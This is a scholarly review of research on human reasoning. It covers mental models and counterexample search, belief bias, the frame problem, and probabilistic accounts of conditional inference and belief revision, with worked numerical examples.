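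Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999), in *Falsifying mental models*, ran four experiments to test whether people search for counterexamples. If they do, they should construct more models for premises that allow several than for premises that allow only one. In the first experiment, participants solved syllogisms and indicated which other conclusions they had considered. In the other three, they drew diagrams that fitted the premises. Participants did not construct more models for the premises that allowed several in any of the experiments, and those who constructed more models were no more accurate overall.

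Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Strategies in syllogistic reasoning*, reported more favourable evidence in the same year. In two of their four experiments, people reasoned with pencil and paper. In the third, they tried to refute conclusions by building a visible model that fitted the premises but not the conclusion, and in the fourth they drew their own conclusions. People with no training in logic could construct counterexamples. Their steps resembled those of Johnson-Laird's computer program, although they interpreted the premises and searched in many more ways than the program did.

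These results are compatible, because asking someone for a refutation tests whether she can find one, while Newstead and his co-workers studied whether people look for one unprompted. Chater and Oaksford interpret the evidence as showing that people can construct alternative models but tend not to do so spontaneously. The diagrams are an imperfect record, since a participant may consider a second model without drawing it. But if unrecorded searches were common, they should have shown up in the accuracy of the people who did record several models.

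The theory's best-known prediction, that problems with several models are harder, would hold even if people never searched for alternative models. A person who builds only one model will be right on a one-model problem. On a three-model problem, she may well draw a conclusion that is false in the other two models, such as "no athletes are chemists" in the problem about the bakers. So we cannot infer from the greater difficulty of such problems whether people search for alternatives.

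A more recent experiment suggests that people consider few models even when a task encourages them to consider many. Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni (2024), in *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave 50 people all 64 syllogisms and asked them to select every possible conclusion. A conclusion is possible if it is true in at least one model of the premises. On average, 7.25 of the eight options were possible, but people selected about three. About 98% of their selections were correct, but they missed almost two-thirds of the possible conclusions.

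Part of the shortfall probably comes from how participants understood "some". Only 13 of the 50 thought that "some" could include "all", and when people selected an "all" conclusion, they left out the matching "some" conclusion about 40% of the time. This can't explain the whole shortfall, because people who selected a "some" conclusion added the stronger matching "all" conclusion only 13% of the time, although both were usually possible.

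### Hot ice cream and cheap diamonds

If people usually stop at one model, the next thing to ask is where that model comes from. Experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes, give part of the answer. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* has two examples with nonsense words as middle terms:

- If no ice cream is a von, and some vons are hot, then some ice creams are not hot.
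- If nothing expensive is a met, and some mets are diamonds, then some diamonds are not expensive.

The second argument is valid, because the diamonds that are mets cannot be expensive. The first is invalid, but people are more likely to accept it. It has the same form as the problem about the bakers, with vons in place of bakers, hot things in place of athletes and ice creams in place of chemists. Its conclusion is false only if every ice cream is hot. People might well imagine that all the chemists are athletes, but hardly anyone imagines that all ice cream is hot.

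In the classic experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Acceptance fell to 8% when the arguments had the same logical form but unbelievable conclusions. Belief had a weaker effect on valid arguments, so logic made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable.

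One explanation is that people search for counterexamples, but their beliefs determine when they do so. According to the mental-model account described in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people accept a believable conclusion that fits their first model and look for other models only when the conclusion is unbelievable. They therefore detect invalid arguments mainly when they don't believe the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) found support for this in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Logic and belief stopped interacting when the premises alone determined whether the conclusion was true or false. In such cases no further model could change the verdict, so searching for one would make no difference.

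Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, doubted that the data could support any such conclusion. A person who accepts an argument may have reasoned or guessed, and people guess "valid" more readily when the conclusion is believable. They applied a model with separate probabilities for reasoning and guessing to 22 earlier studies. A typical study yields four acceptance rates, for valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The model has six parameters, a probability of successful reasoning for each of the four kinds of argument and a guessing rate for each of the two kinds of conclusion. Four rates can't determine six parameters, so data from these studies can't distinguish the rival explanations.

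They then ran more experiments and proposed a theory in which people build only one model of the premises. If the conclusion is believable, they try to build a model in which it is true, and if it is unbelievable, they try to build one in which it is false. With the ice creams, a person easily finds a model in which some are cold, and accepts the conclusion. With the diamonds, she tries to find a model in which they are all expensive, and if she keeps track of the premises she will fail, because the mets make such a model impossible. So people reason better about conclusions they find unbelievable, and they do so without searching through alternative models.

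Defenders of the search account replied that Klauer and colleagues had misrepresented it in their model, and that it could explain all the new experimental results. The dispute over search is therefore less settled than Chater and Oaksford's review suggests. But both sides agree that beliefs affect what people do with models, which is enough for the review's argument. On one account beliefs help to build the model, and on the other they determine whether a reasoner accepts it as it stands.

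Mental-model theorists had said little about how beliefs help to build the first model. Johnson-Laird's program for syllogisms translates each premise into a small model and combines the two. It doesn't use beliefs, so it builds models the same way whether the content is hot ice cream or athletic chemists. Chater and Oaksford noted that this part of the theory had changed little since the 1970s, although the evidence now indicated that most of the explanation had to come from it.

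Chater and Oaksford argued against defending the theory by limiting it to problems about letters and numbers, where beliefs about things like ice cream play no part. They objected that nobody wants a theory only of laboratory puzzles, and that people use knowledge even in abstract puzzles. Walter Schroyens and colleagues, who work with mental models, had found that people's judgments of how likely a counterexample is depend on what they know about the sizes of the sets involved, even if the sets are only letters and numbers. For example, people apparently take into account that only one number is 2 and many are not.

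### Evans's heuristics and two kinds of rationality

Evans, another former student of Wason's, doubted that people doing the selection task were reasoning at all. On his account, quick heuristics first select what seems relevant, and deliberate thought then works only on that. One of these, the not-heuristic, is based on Wason's observation that denying something usually leaves the topic unchanged. For example, "The train is not late" is still about lateness. The heuristic explains why people testing a rule about cards that do not have a 2 still turn over the 2.

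Chater and Oaksford pointed out that the topic of "The train is not late" depends on who says it and why. A passenger on the platform who says it ironically is talking about the lateness of trains. A passenger who says it urgently to the ticket seller means that the train is on time and about to leave. A listener can tell the two apart only if she knows about stations, irony and people in a hurry. Evans's heuristic therefore gives the right topic in the usual case, but the listener needs the general knowledge that the heuristic seemed to replace to recognize an unusual one. Chater and Oaksford also thought that the heuristics stayed very close to the data. Evans had found that people attend to what a rule names, and he explained this by saying that they find it relevant.

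Evans and his collaborator David Over also distinguished two kinds of rationality. People have the first kind if their thinking and acting generally achieve their goals reliably and efficiently, and the second if they have reasons for what they do that conform to a normative theory such as logic. Evans and Over held that people have a good deal of the first and little of the second. This explains how people can manage their lives even though 96% of them fail Wason's task.

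Chater and Oaksford thought it left the success of everyday thought unexplained. If people's reasoning follows a good theory, whatever justifies the theory also explains why their reasoning works. One justification for probability theory is the Dutch book argument, which shows that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 should think 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it does not. If she buys both, she pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

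This is a good reason to keep one's beliefs consistent, but it explains less about everyday success than Chater and Oaksford suggest. A person can avoid every Dutch book and still be wrong about nearly everything. She could, for instance, be confident that coins open doors and keep all her other beliefs consistent with that. To cope well with the world, she also needs beliefs that are roughly true and the ability to think of them at the right time. Probability theory supplies neither, so their account has the same gap here as Evans's.

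### Where the probabilities come from

Chater and Oaksford listed the ways in which theorists had left the problem of general knowledge to some other mental process, and included their own 1994 paper on the selection task. For the rule about tripe and sickness, a participant has to know that hardly anyone eats tripe. The model in that paper takes this knowledge as given and does not explain how she acquired it.

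She also has to decide whether she is testing a rule, like the one about tripe, or enforcing one, like a minimum drinking age. When the wording does not make this clear, she has to work it out from what she knows about laws and digestion before it makes sense to ask which formula to apply.

The mind need not represent probabilities as numbers. Chater and Oaksford suggest that the activity of a unit in a neural network might represent a probability. But this concerns only how the mind might store a probability, and the unit would still need to become active to the right degree for the right reasons.

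### Peter changes the locks

Chater and Oaksford show the size of the problem with the sentence "While John was away, Peter changed all the locks in the house." A reader will probably infer that Peter does not want John to get in, that John has a key, and that the two have fallen out. None of this follows logically. If the next sentence is "John had rung to say that someone had stolen his keys", Peter is instead doing John a favour.

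To infer the quarrel, a reader needs to know that locks secure doors, that people normally enter houses through doors, and that the old key will not open the new lock. She also needs some idea of how people who share a house behave when they are angry, and perhaps of the law on breaking and entering. Chater and Oaksford then point out that one of these beliefs, that John's key will not open the new lock, depends on knowing that each lock is paired with its own keys, that the pairing does not change from day to day, that new locks by convention do not fit old keys, and that John's key does not change when Peter changes the locks.

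The last of these is the frame problem again. The sentence doesn't mention John's key, so a reader has to assume that it stays as it was. Any of the others could fail too. For example, a locksmith can fit a new lock that works with the old key, so John can still get in.

Chater and Oaksford call this the "fractal" character of everyday reasoning. In a fractal, each part is as intricate as the whole. Similarly, each step in an everyday inference needs as much background knowledge as the whole inference, and so does each step in justifying that step. A theorist therefore cannot make the problem easier by dividing it into smaller inferences.

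This is convincing as a claim about justification, because a sceptic can challenge any supporting belief, and any answer will rely on further beliefs that she can also challenge. It cannot be literally true of what goes on in a reader's head, because the reader would never finish reading the sentence. Most readers surely do not derive "old keys don't open new locks" from anything. They learned it once, remember it, and use it without asking why. Noticing when it fails is still difficult. A reader who learns that Peter posted a small parcel to John that morning may revise her whole view of the two men if it occurs to her that the parcel could contain a key.

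The example also explains why the review treats reasoning as part of general cognition and doubts that the mind has a separate system for it. The reader made her inferences while understanding a sentence, much as she would when following a story, without being set a problem. Some of these inferences may come more from the sentence itself than from knowledge about locks. A speaker who mentions that John was away presumably thinks his absence matters, and it matters more if Peter acted behind his back than if a lock had worn out.

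Chater and Oaksford thought Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks were an important advance on logic here, but only a beginning, because they work well only when each proposition depends directly on few others. They did not believe everyday knowledge has so few direct connections. In the case of Peter and John, knowledge of locks, friendship, property and the post may all bear on the same conclusion.

### Is it one problem or three?

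If a reasoner had a probability for every complete description of how things might be, she could find the most plausible model by picking the most probable description that fits the premises. She could call a piece of information relevant to a conclusion if learning it would change the conclusion's probability. The only remaining problem would be how to get the probabilities.

The reverse does not hold, because someone who knows only which model is most plausible does not know how probable it is or what the alternatives are. The two approaches can even give opposite answers. Suppose John comes home, finds the new locks, and wonders whether Peter will give him a key. The numbers in this example are invented.

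| Why Peter changed the locks | Probability | Will he give John a key? |
|---|---|---|
| They have quarrelled | 0.4 | No |
| A burglar took the spare keys | 0.3 | Yes |
| The old lock jammed | 0.3 | Yes |

In the most plausible model, in which there was a quarrel, John gets no key. But he gets one in two other models, each with a probability of 0.3, so his total probability of getting a key is 0.6. John would look for a hotel if he reasoned only from the most plausible model, but would ring Peter if he added up the probabilities.

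They also differ about what is relevant. If a neighbour tells John the old lock was working perfectly, that rules out the third model and raises the probability of the quarrel to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The John who reasons from one model has no reason to change his mind, since the quarrel was already the most plausible model. The other John should change his, because the probability of a key falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Other news might raise the burglary to 0.5 and lower the jammed lock to 0.1. The first John would then change his mind, because the burglary is now the most plausible model, but the second would not, because the two models still add up to 0.6. So a theorist cannot say which information is relevant without specifying how the reasoner uses it.

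Another drawback of choosing one model is that the answer depends on how finely the reasoner divides the possibilities. If John counts the burglary and the jammed lock as a single model, "something was wrong with the old lock or its keys", that model has a probability of 0.6 and is chosen over the quarrel, even though nothing about Peter has changed. Adding up probabilities gives the same answer however John divides the possibilities.

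The two methods can disagree in this way only when no model has a probability above 0.5. If one does, every conclusion that is true in it is also more likely than not, because the conclusion's probability is at least as high as the model's. That may cover many everyday cases, where one explanation is far better than its rivals, but it will not cover detailed models. If a situation has 20 independent details and the reasoner is 0.9 sure of each, her most plausible complete model has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. That model is probably wrong somewhere, though she can still rely on it for any one detail.

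Brand and colleagues offer some evidence on whether people treat the questions as different. One group marked the conclusions that were possible, 49 other people marked those they considered likely, and 100 had marked those that must be true. The answers for "likely" fell between the other two. The most common set of answers for "likely" matched the one for "possible" on 94% of the syllogisms and the one for "necessary" on 78%. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking gave "likely" answers closer to the "necessary" ones. The computer program that implements mental models did not reproduce the pattern.

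If people read both kinds of answer off one model, their judgments of "likely" and "possible" should be much the same, and to a large extent they are. But these syllogisms gave participants little to base a probability on, so the result does not show what people do when they know as much as John knows about Peter. As far as the review goes, world knowledge is a source of difficulty for all three approaches, though each needs something different from it. A theory of mental models needs knowledge to supply one good model quickly, while a probabilistic theory also needs the alternatives and their weights.

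### Pickering and Chater's pessimism

Chater had earlier been more pessimistic. In 1995 he and the psychologist Martin Pickering argued that computational explanation works only for mental processes that do not draw on general knowledge, and they defended the claim two years later in *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind*. People explain knowledge-rich thought every day by giving reasons. If a woman moves house, we explain it by her beliefs that her area is dangerous and that she can afford a better one. Pickering and Chater held that nobody would ever turn such reasons into a description of a mechanism. On their view, no part of mental life has both kinds of explanation.

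Chater and Oaksford argued largely from the record of artificial intelligence. Programs could solve problems in chess or geometry, where someone can specify every state and permitted move in advance. But a person who has lost her house key may remember that the neighbours are on holiday, so there is no point in ringing their doorbell, and no list of permitted moves would have included that fact. Expert systems had followed the same pattern. DENDRAL could identify organic molecules from laboratory measurements because the task needs much specialized chemistry and almost no common sense. Programs for legal judgments did badly because law regulates everyday life. One of the few in use handled accident compensation claims in New Zealand, where the government had changed the law to make it easier to computerize, and claimants could still appeal to a court when the program got it wrong.

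Pickering and Chater's critics, Morris and Richardson, compared simple problems to fruit flies, which geneticists study to learn about more complicated animals. Pickering and Chater replied that the analogy fails because simple problems differ in kind from everyday reasoning. Following Fodor, they held that any belief may bear on any other, and concluded that a process that draws on some general knowledge draws on all of it. On this view, a researcher would have to formalize everything a person knows before explaining a single everyday inference.

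The conclusion is stronger than the premise, because even if any belief could be relevant to an inference, most inferences may need only a few, and Fodor's observation does not show that there is no good way of finding them. His other observation, that a belief's plausibility depends on the whole system of beliefs, is harder to answer, since it suggests that people cannot judge even the relevant beliefs without some grasp of the rest. But people do make everyday inferences, and their brains are physical systems, so some mechanism produces those inferences. The record of artificial intelligence up to 1997 is good evidence that researchers could not write that mechanism down by hand, fact by fact. It is weaker evidence that no computational theory could describe it, particularly a theory in which the system learns what it knows.

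By 2001 Chater had moved to a milder position. He and Oaksford asked for theories that would explain people's judgments of what is plausible, probable or relevant, which existing theories took for granted. That request makes sense only if such theories are possible. The theory would have to work in real time, in a brain made of slow and noisy neurons, whereas the known methods for both logic and probability slow down drastically as knowledge grows. They mentioned neural networks as one direction worth exploring, since a network can carry out probabilistic inference with many simple units working in parallel. But they wrote that nobody had much idea how a network could take account of everything a person knows, and they thought the challenge would probably last into the next millennium.

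## Conditional inference as belief revision, 2000 to 2020

The 2001 review left open where a reasoner's probabilities come from. Much depends on these probabilities in the model of the four conditional inferences that Oaksford, Chater and Larkin proposed in *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference* (2000). They assumed that people accept a conclusion to the degree that it is probable given the premise that comes with the rule. Someone who hears "if p then q" and then "q" would accept p to the degree P(p|q).

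The model has three parameters: P(p), P(q) and the exception rate ε, which is the probability of not-q given p. Together they determine the probability of each combination of p and q being true or false.

| | q | not-q |
|---|---|---|
| p | P(p) × (1 − ε) | P(p) × ε |
| not-p | P(q) − P(p) × (1 − ε) | 1 − P(q) − P(p) × ε |

Suppose that P(p) is 0.5, P(q) is 0.8 and ε is 0.1. Out of 100 cases, 45 have both p and q, 5 have p without q, 35 have q without p, and 15 have neither. These counts determine the probability of each of the four inferences.

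| Inference | Relevant cases | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| MP (p, so q) | 45 of the 50 cases with p | 0.90 |
| MT (not-q, so not-p) | 15 of the 20 cases with not-q | 0.75 |
| AC (q, so p) | 45 of the 80 cases with q | 0.56 |
| DA (not-p, so not-q) | 15 of the 50 cases with not-p | 0.30 |

People usually accept modus ponens most often, followed by modus tollens, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. In Oaksford and Chater's model, the acceptance of modus ponens for "if p then q" depends only on the exception rate, which is how often q is false when p is true. Acceptance of the other three inferences also depends on how common p and q are.

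### Conclusions with "not"

The model's first job was to explain a preference that Jonathan Evans had discovered by putting "not" into one or both halves of a rule. People accept an inference more readily when its conclusion is negative. Oaksford and colleagues combined seven earlier studies and found these acceptance rates:

| Inference | Negative conclusion | Affirmative conclusion |
|---|---|---|
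| DA | 60% | 39% |
| AC | 75% | 63% |
| MT | 71% | 38% |

They explain the preference by the size of the categories. "Johnny didn't serve coffee" usually means that he served some other drink, and many more drinks are not coffee than are. A negative conclusion is therefore likely to be true before any argument for it. In the model, a more probable conclusion makes DA, AC and MT stronger. If P(q) falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, not-q becomes twice as probable, and the probability of the DA conclusion rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

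Evans and his co-workers instead attributed the differences to double negation. From "if not-p then q" and "not-q", MT yields "not not-p", and a reasoner needs a further step to reach p. This step occurs in MT and DA but not in AC, so it cannot explain the difference of 12 percentage points for AC. But the difference is about twice as large for DA and three times as large for MT, so double negation may well contribute to those.

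Evans and Simon Handley found in 1999 that the preference disappeared when the second premise denied something only implicitly, for example "the letter is K" instead of "the letter is not A". People then often refused to draw the inference. The probabilistic reply is that the two premises carry different information. Suppose that of 100 birds, 40 are ravens (30 of them black), 15 are crows (ten black) and 45 are robins (none black). Of the 60 birds that are not ravens, 50 are not black, so "it is not a raven, so it is not black" has a probability of 0.83. Only five of the 15 crows are not black, so "it is a crow, so it is not black" has a probability of 0.33. The example shows that it can be reasonable to treat the premises differently, though with letters and numbers it is less clear what people would know about K that they do not know about "not A".

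### Three experiments

If negation matters only because it makes conclusions probable, then probable conclusions without "not" should have the same effect. In the first experiment, 30 students read about a machine that prints colored shapes on cards and has developed a fault, such as printing all the triangles in blue. The instructions stated how many cards had each shape and color. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated inferences with probable conclusions 5.64 on average and those with improbable conclusions 5.00. The difference was significant for DA, AC and MT separately.

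The students also rated the opposite conclusions, for example that a card that is not a triangle *is* blue. None of these follows logically, so a theory that people apply logical rules gives no reason to expect some to be more acceptable than others. In the probabilistic model, the probability of each opposite conclusion is one minus that of the standard conclusion. The average ratings of the standard and opposite conclusions had a correlation of −0.95.

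The second experiment, with 25 students, used letters and numbers and a rule without exceptions (ε = 0), for which the model gives MT a probability of 1 however common p and q are. As predicted, the effect of a probable conclusion disappeared for MT and remained for DA and AC. The clearest test compared two nearly identical packs of 1,000 cards. In both, 990 cards had the rule's letter on the front and its number on the back. The other ten had a different letter, and nine of them also had a different number in one pack, but only one did in the other. The probability of DA is therefore 0.9 for the first pack and 0.1 for the second. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students' ratings averaged 1.04 and −1.04. Since the rule's wording and the logic are the same for both packs, this is strong evidence that people can use frequencies when they have them.

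The third experiment tested what people do when nobody gives them frequencies. It used everyday rules, such as "if a drink is whisky then it is drunk from a cup", and 20 students judged how common each property was only after the inference task. Probable conclusions again got higher ratings than less probable ones, 2.30 against 1.59, though for DA the effect was significant only when the experimenters left out one rule. MP also got higher ratings when q was common. The formula for MP explains this only if people also expect fewer exceptions to rules with a common q.

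For each student, the experimenters found the values of P(p) and P(q) that best reproduced the ratings and compared them with the student's own judgments of how common the properties were. The fitted values and the judgments were positively correlated for nine students, unrelated for seven and negatively correlated for four. The model fitted the ratings well, but it had two adjustable quantities for every three ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people are drawn to probable conclusions than that they calculate from their beliefs about frequencies.

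Oaksford and colleagues expected some mismatch between the tasks. People draw inferences with a rule mostly where its antecedent is likely. For example, someone is more likely to need the knowledge that donkeys are stubborn on a farm, where the probability of meeting a donkey is much higher than usual, than in her kitchen. The probability of the antecedent, P(p), should therefore be higher in an inference task than in the selection task, where people test a rule that holds across many situations. In the 2003 comparison, the best average value of P(p) for inference was 0.54, more than twice the value for selection. This fits the explanation, but it also means that researchers cannot apply the probabilities from one task to another without knowing what situation the reasoner has in mind.

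### The gap between MP and MT

Oaksford and Chater's 2003 paper compared three models on data from 65 experiments on conditional inference, with 2,774 participants and only abstract content. A logical model, which allowed for errors and for people who took "if" to mean "if and only if", explained 56% of the variation in the average study. The conditional probability model explained 84.5%, and a model based on mental models explained 88.4%. The mental models account did better in 45 of the 65 studies, although the difference in the averages was not statistically significant. Oaksford and Chater preferred their own conditional probability model because it explains nearly as much without assumptions about how people fail to carry out a logical task.

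Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken's version of mental models did better still, beating the probability model by about eight percentage points. In their version, people search their memory for counterexamples before accepting a conclusion. Oaksford and Chater objected that its best-fitting values make no sense as probabilities. The values for three of the four kinds of case add up to more than 1, which leaves a negative probability for the case with p and q. The objection works if the chance of recalling a case must equal the chance that such a case exists. A defender could deny that the two must be equal, since people may easily recall rare cases.

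The probability model's main weakness is that it underestimates MP, which about 97% of participants accepted. With the best average values, P(p) at 0.54, P(q) at 0.73 and ε at 0.11, the model gives MP a probability of only 0.89 and MT 0.78. The observed gap between MP and MT is about twice as wide, because roughly three-quarters of people accept MT. Adjusting the three values creates a different error. Getting MP to 0.97, MT to 0.75 and AC to 0.65 requires P(p) at 0.62, P(q) at 0.93 and ε at 0.03, and these values give DA a probability of only 0.15, although about half of participants accept it.

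Oaksford and Chater proposed a repair in their 2007 book *Bayesian Rationality*. Hearing "the key was turned" gives a listener no reason to doubt the rule that the car starts when the key is turned. But "the car did not start" usually suggests that someone tried to start it and failed, which would be an exception to the rule. The listener therefore trusts the rule less before working out whether the key was turned.

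In the original example, suppose that hearing not-q raises the exception rate from 0.1 to 0.25, while P(p) stays at 0.5 and P(q) at 0.8. Of every 100 cases, 12.5 now have p without q, and 7.5 have neither. The probability of not-p given not-q is therefore 7.5/20, or 0.375, half its original value. MP stays at 0.90, because learning p gives no reason to doubt the rule.

The change does not have to be this large. Oaksford and Chater also apply it to AC and DA, whose premises may likewise suggest exceptions. If ε is 0.03 for MP and 0.15 for the other three, with P(p) at 0.52 and P(q) at 0.68, the model gives 0.97 for MP, 0.75 for MT, 0.65 for AC and 0.50 for DA, which is very close to people's responses. But a good fit proves little when four adjustable quantities are fitted to four percentages. Ann Wolf and colleagues provided better support in 2012, when they found that people lower their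 confidence in a conditional after they see a counterexample. Oaksford and Chater cite this finding in their later review.

### What ordinary updating allows

The repair breaks the ordinary Bayesian rule that a person who learns a fact adopts the probabilities she already held given that fact. Before hearing anything, the reasoner in the example assigned not-p a probability of 0.75 given not-q. If she learns only not-q, the rule requires her to believe not-p with probability 0.75. To arrive at 0.375, she has to change this conditional probability when she learns not-q. Philosophers call the requirement that it stay the same invariance, or rigidity.

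The reasoner may be justified, because she learned not only not-q but also that somebody thought it worth saying. Suppose a speaker is five times as likely to mention that a car did not start if somebody tried to start it. The five cases in which the key was turned then each count five times, and the probability that nobody turned it is 15/(15 + 25), or 0.375. Ordinary updating thus gives the same figure as before, with no change to the exception rate. On this account, the reasoner knows something about conversation that the table leaves out. The explanation is attractive for everyday talk but less so for the laboratory, where the experimenter states every premise because the design requires it.

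Unterhuber and Schurz raise a related difficulty, arguing that the model of conditional inference has to use frequencies as well as degrees of belief, which Oaksford and Chater deny. Once a person is certain that the car did not start this morning, she cannot think it 75% likely that it started if the key was turned. The belief that falls from 0.9 to 0.75 must be about how the car behaves in general, while the conclusion about the key is about one morning.

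The 2007 proposal treated the fall as learning about the rule from a single counterexample. For example, suppose Ann thinks it 90% likely that her car is sound and starts on 98% of attempts, and 10% likely that it has a fault and starts on half of them. Her probability that it will start is therefore 0.93. If it fails once, the fault becomes 74% likely, and her probability that it will start the next time drops to 0.63. One failure lowers her estimate this much because she already thought a fault was possible. Someone with no idea that cars can develop faults would learn much less from it. Oaksford and Chater later doubted that the method would generalize.

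Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, had extended ordinary updating to evidence that leaves a person unsure. If her probability for p changes to P₁(p), then her new probability for q is

P₁(q) = P₀(q|p) × P₁(p) + P₀(q|not-p) × (1 − P₁(p))

where P₀ stands for her probabilities before the change. Suppose Ann hears what sounds like a key turning and is now 0.8 sure that it was. If the car starts 90% of the time when the key is turned and 5% of the time when it is not, her new probability that the car started is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.73. Jiaying Zhao and Daniel Osherson found in 2010 that people's conclusions follow Jeffrey's rule well when they supply all the other probabilities themselves. But the rule keeps P(q|p) the same, so it cannot produce the fall in confidence that the repair needs. Zhao and Osherson also found that people respect invariance in some tasks and not in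 others.

A more general method is to change one's beliefs as little as the new information permits. A common measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler distance between the new probabilities and the old,

P₁(case) × log(P₁(case)/P₀(case)), added up over the four cases in the table

If the reasoner learns that p is certain, the smallest change is the one given by ordinary updating. If p only becomes more probable, it is the one given by Jeffrey conditionalization. The method also works when the new information concerns the rule itself. Suppose the reasoner in the example learns that P(q|p) is 0.75 instead of 0.9. The smallest change lowers P(p) from 0.5 to about 0.48 and P(q) from 0.8 to about 0.72. The probability of not-p given not-q becomes 0.57, compared with 0.375 if P(p) and P(q) are held fixed.

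It is a little odd that hearing that a car is less reliable should make someone think it less likely that anyone turned the key. A more important limitation is that minimizing distance only determines how a change spreads, not whether the car's silence should reduce P(q|p) or whether the new value should be 0.75. Oaksford and Chater (2013), in *Dynamic inference and everyday conditional reasoning in the new paradigm*, concluded that the rational constraints on this kind of change remained unclear. A reader who hears that Peter has changed the locks faces the same difficulty. The new information bears on many of her beliefs, and she must decide which ones to give up before she can apply the mathematics.

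### Is confidence in a conditional a conditional probability?

The model assumes that people who believe "if p then q" to degree 0.9 think that 90% of the cases with p are cases with q. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over tested this assumption, known as the Equation, directly in 2003, and so did Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm. Both groups told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack and asked how likely a conditional was to be true of a card from it.

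In a pack of this sort, four yellow cards have a circle, six yellow cards have a diamond, and 30 cards are red. How likely is it that if a card is yellow, it has a circle? The Equation gives 4/10, or 0.4. The material conditional is true of every card except the six yellow diamonds, so its probability is 34/40, or 0.85. Adding red cards raises the second answer but does not change the first. The largest group of participants answered in line with the Equation. A sizeable minority gave the probability that a card is both yellow and a circle, here 4/40, and hardly anyone gave the probability of the material conditional. Mental-model theorists could explain the minority as people who consider only the first model of a conditional, in which p and q are both true, but this does not explain the largest group's answers.

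Later experiments also weakened the main philosophical objection to the Equation, Lewis's triviality result. The proof assumes that the Equation still holds after someone learns a further fact. Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge reported in 2013 that people's judgments do not support this assumption. Their finding removes the conflict between the Equation and the data, but theorists still have to explain how people judge a conditional in the light of a further fact.

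The packs of cards were not a good test of conditionals whose halves have nothing to do with each other. Suppose Ann's car starts 95% of the time, whatever she wears. By the Equation, "if Ann wears her green coat, the car will start" has a probability of 0.95. Most people would hesitate to agree, because the conditional seems to say that the coat makes some difference. A simple measure of the difference that p makes to q is

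ΔP = P(q|p) − P(q|not-p)

which is 0 for the coat. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found that judgments of conditionals follow P(q|p) when ΔP is above 0, but much less closely when p is irrelevant to q or makes it less likely.

Researchers disagree about the reason. If relevance is part of what "if" means, the Equation is at best incomplete. If listeners instead assume that nobody would mention an irrelevant coat, that assumption accounts for the effect of relevance, and the Equation can still be an account of meaning. Later experiments by Skovgaard-Olsen and his colleagues favoured the first view. That view would also conflict with Adams's logic, in which "Ann wore her green coat and the car started" supports "if Ann wore her green coat, the car started", because P(q|p) is never lower than P(p and q). On either view, a person who judges a conditional needs to know how often q happens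 without p, which she can only get from world knowledge.

### Does logical form still count?

Even if people rely heavily on probabilities, they might give an argument some extra credit for being valid. Karl Christoph Klauer and his colleagues built a model to measure this, which they called the dual-source model. Participants judge how likely a conclusion is from its content alone, for example that the car started, given that the key was turned. In another session they judge it with the rule stated as a premise. The model treats their answer as a mixture of knowledge and form, which reduces to

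rating = K + w × (1 − K)

K is the probability that comes from knowledge, and w is the weight of the argument's form, which has a different value for each of the four inferences. If K is 0.6 and w is 0.5, stating the rule raises the rating to 0.8.

In *Probabilistic Conditional Reasoning*, Singmann, Klauer and Beller (2016) compared this model with three Bayesian models, including one that treats belief revision as minimizing distance. This model did best on data from seven studies. According to Oaksford and Chater's review, adding the logical component raised the share of variation explained from 80% to 86%. Singmann and colleagues concluded that people use background knowledge much as the Bayesian models assume, and that logical form has a smaller but real effect.

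Oaksford and Chater doubt that the extra six points are evidence of a separate logical system. Benjamin Eva and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2018 that, under some probabilistic interpretations, MP and MT always raise the probability of the conclusion, while DA and AC do not. People who prefer MP and MT may be responding to this reliability without any sense of validity, but nobody has shown that a model based on this idea would fit the seven studies equally well. The dual-source model also relies mostly on K, which it measures by asking people and does not explain.

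The probabilities people assign to an argument's premises limit the range of probabilities they can consistently assign to its conclusion. In the experiments of *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* (Singmann, Klauer and Over, 2014), people's answers fell inside this range more often than chance only for MP and, to a lesser degree, DA. Oaksford and Chater report much the same pattern across a wider set of studies, with reliable results for MP and DA but not for MT and AC. Consistency is a stricter test than whether people tend to accept probable conclusions, and these results limit what the probabilistic account can claim. A defender can blame the complexity of the task, and people did better with single-premise arguments.

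### Possibilities against probabilities

By 2015, mental-model theorists accepted that everyday conditionals are not material conditionals, but they did not accept probability as the replacement. Johnson-Laird and colleagues pointed out that advocates of the probabilistic account disagree among themselves about when a conditional is true and whether people care about p-validity. They also objected that p-validity permits useless conclusions, such as "A and A and A" from "A", and that nobody had described the mental steps people use to carry out the Ramsey test. The complaint about steps is fair, but a theory at the computational level does not try to describe them. The complaint about useless conclusions applies to any standard of validity, since such a standard separates safe conclusions from unsafe ones and does not rank the safe ones by usefulness.

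In *Facts and Possibilities*, Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018) gave up the link between mental models and classical logic. In the earlier theory, "A or B or both" meant that at least one of three cases holds: A alone, B alone, or both. In the new theory, it means that all three cases are possible, unless the listener knows otherwise. "If A then B" likewise means that three cases are possible: A and B, B without A, and neither. This change removes the paradoxes of the material conditional. For example, "If Pam is not well, she has the flu" no longer follows from "Pam is well", because the premise does not establish that her having the flu is possible.

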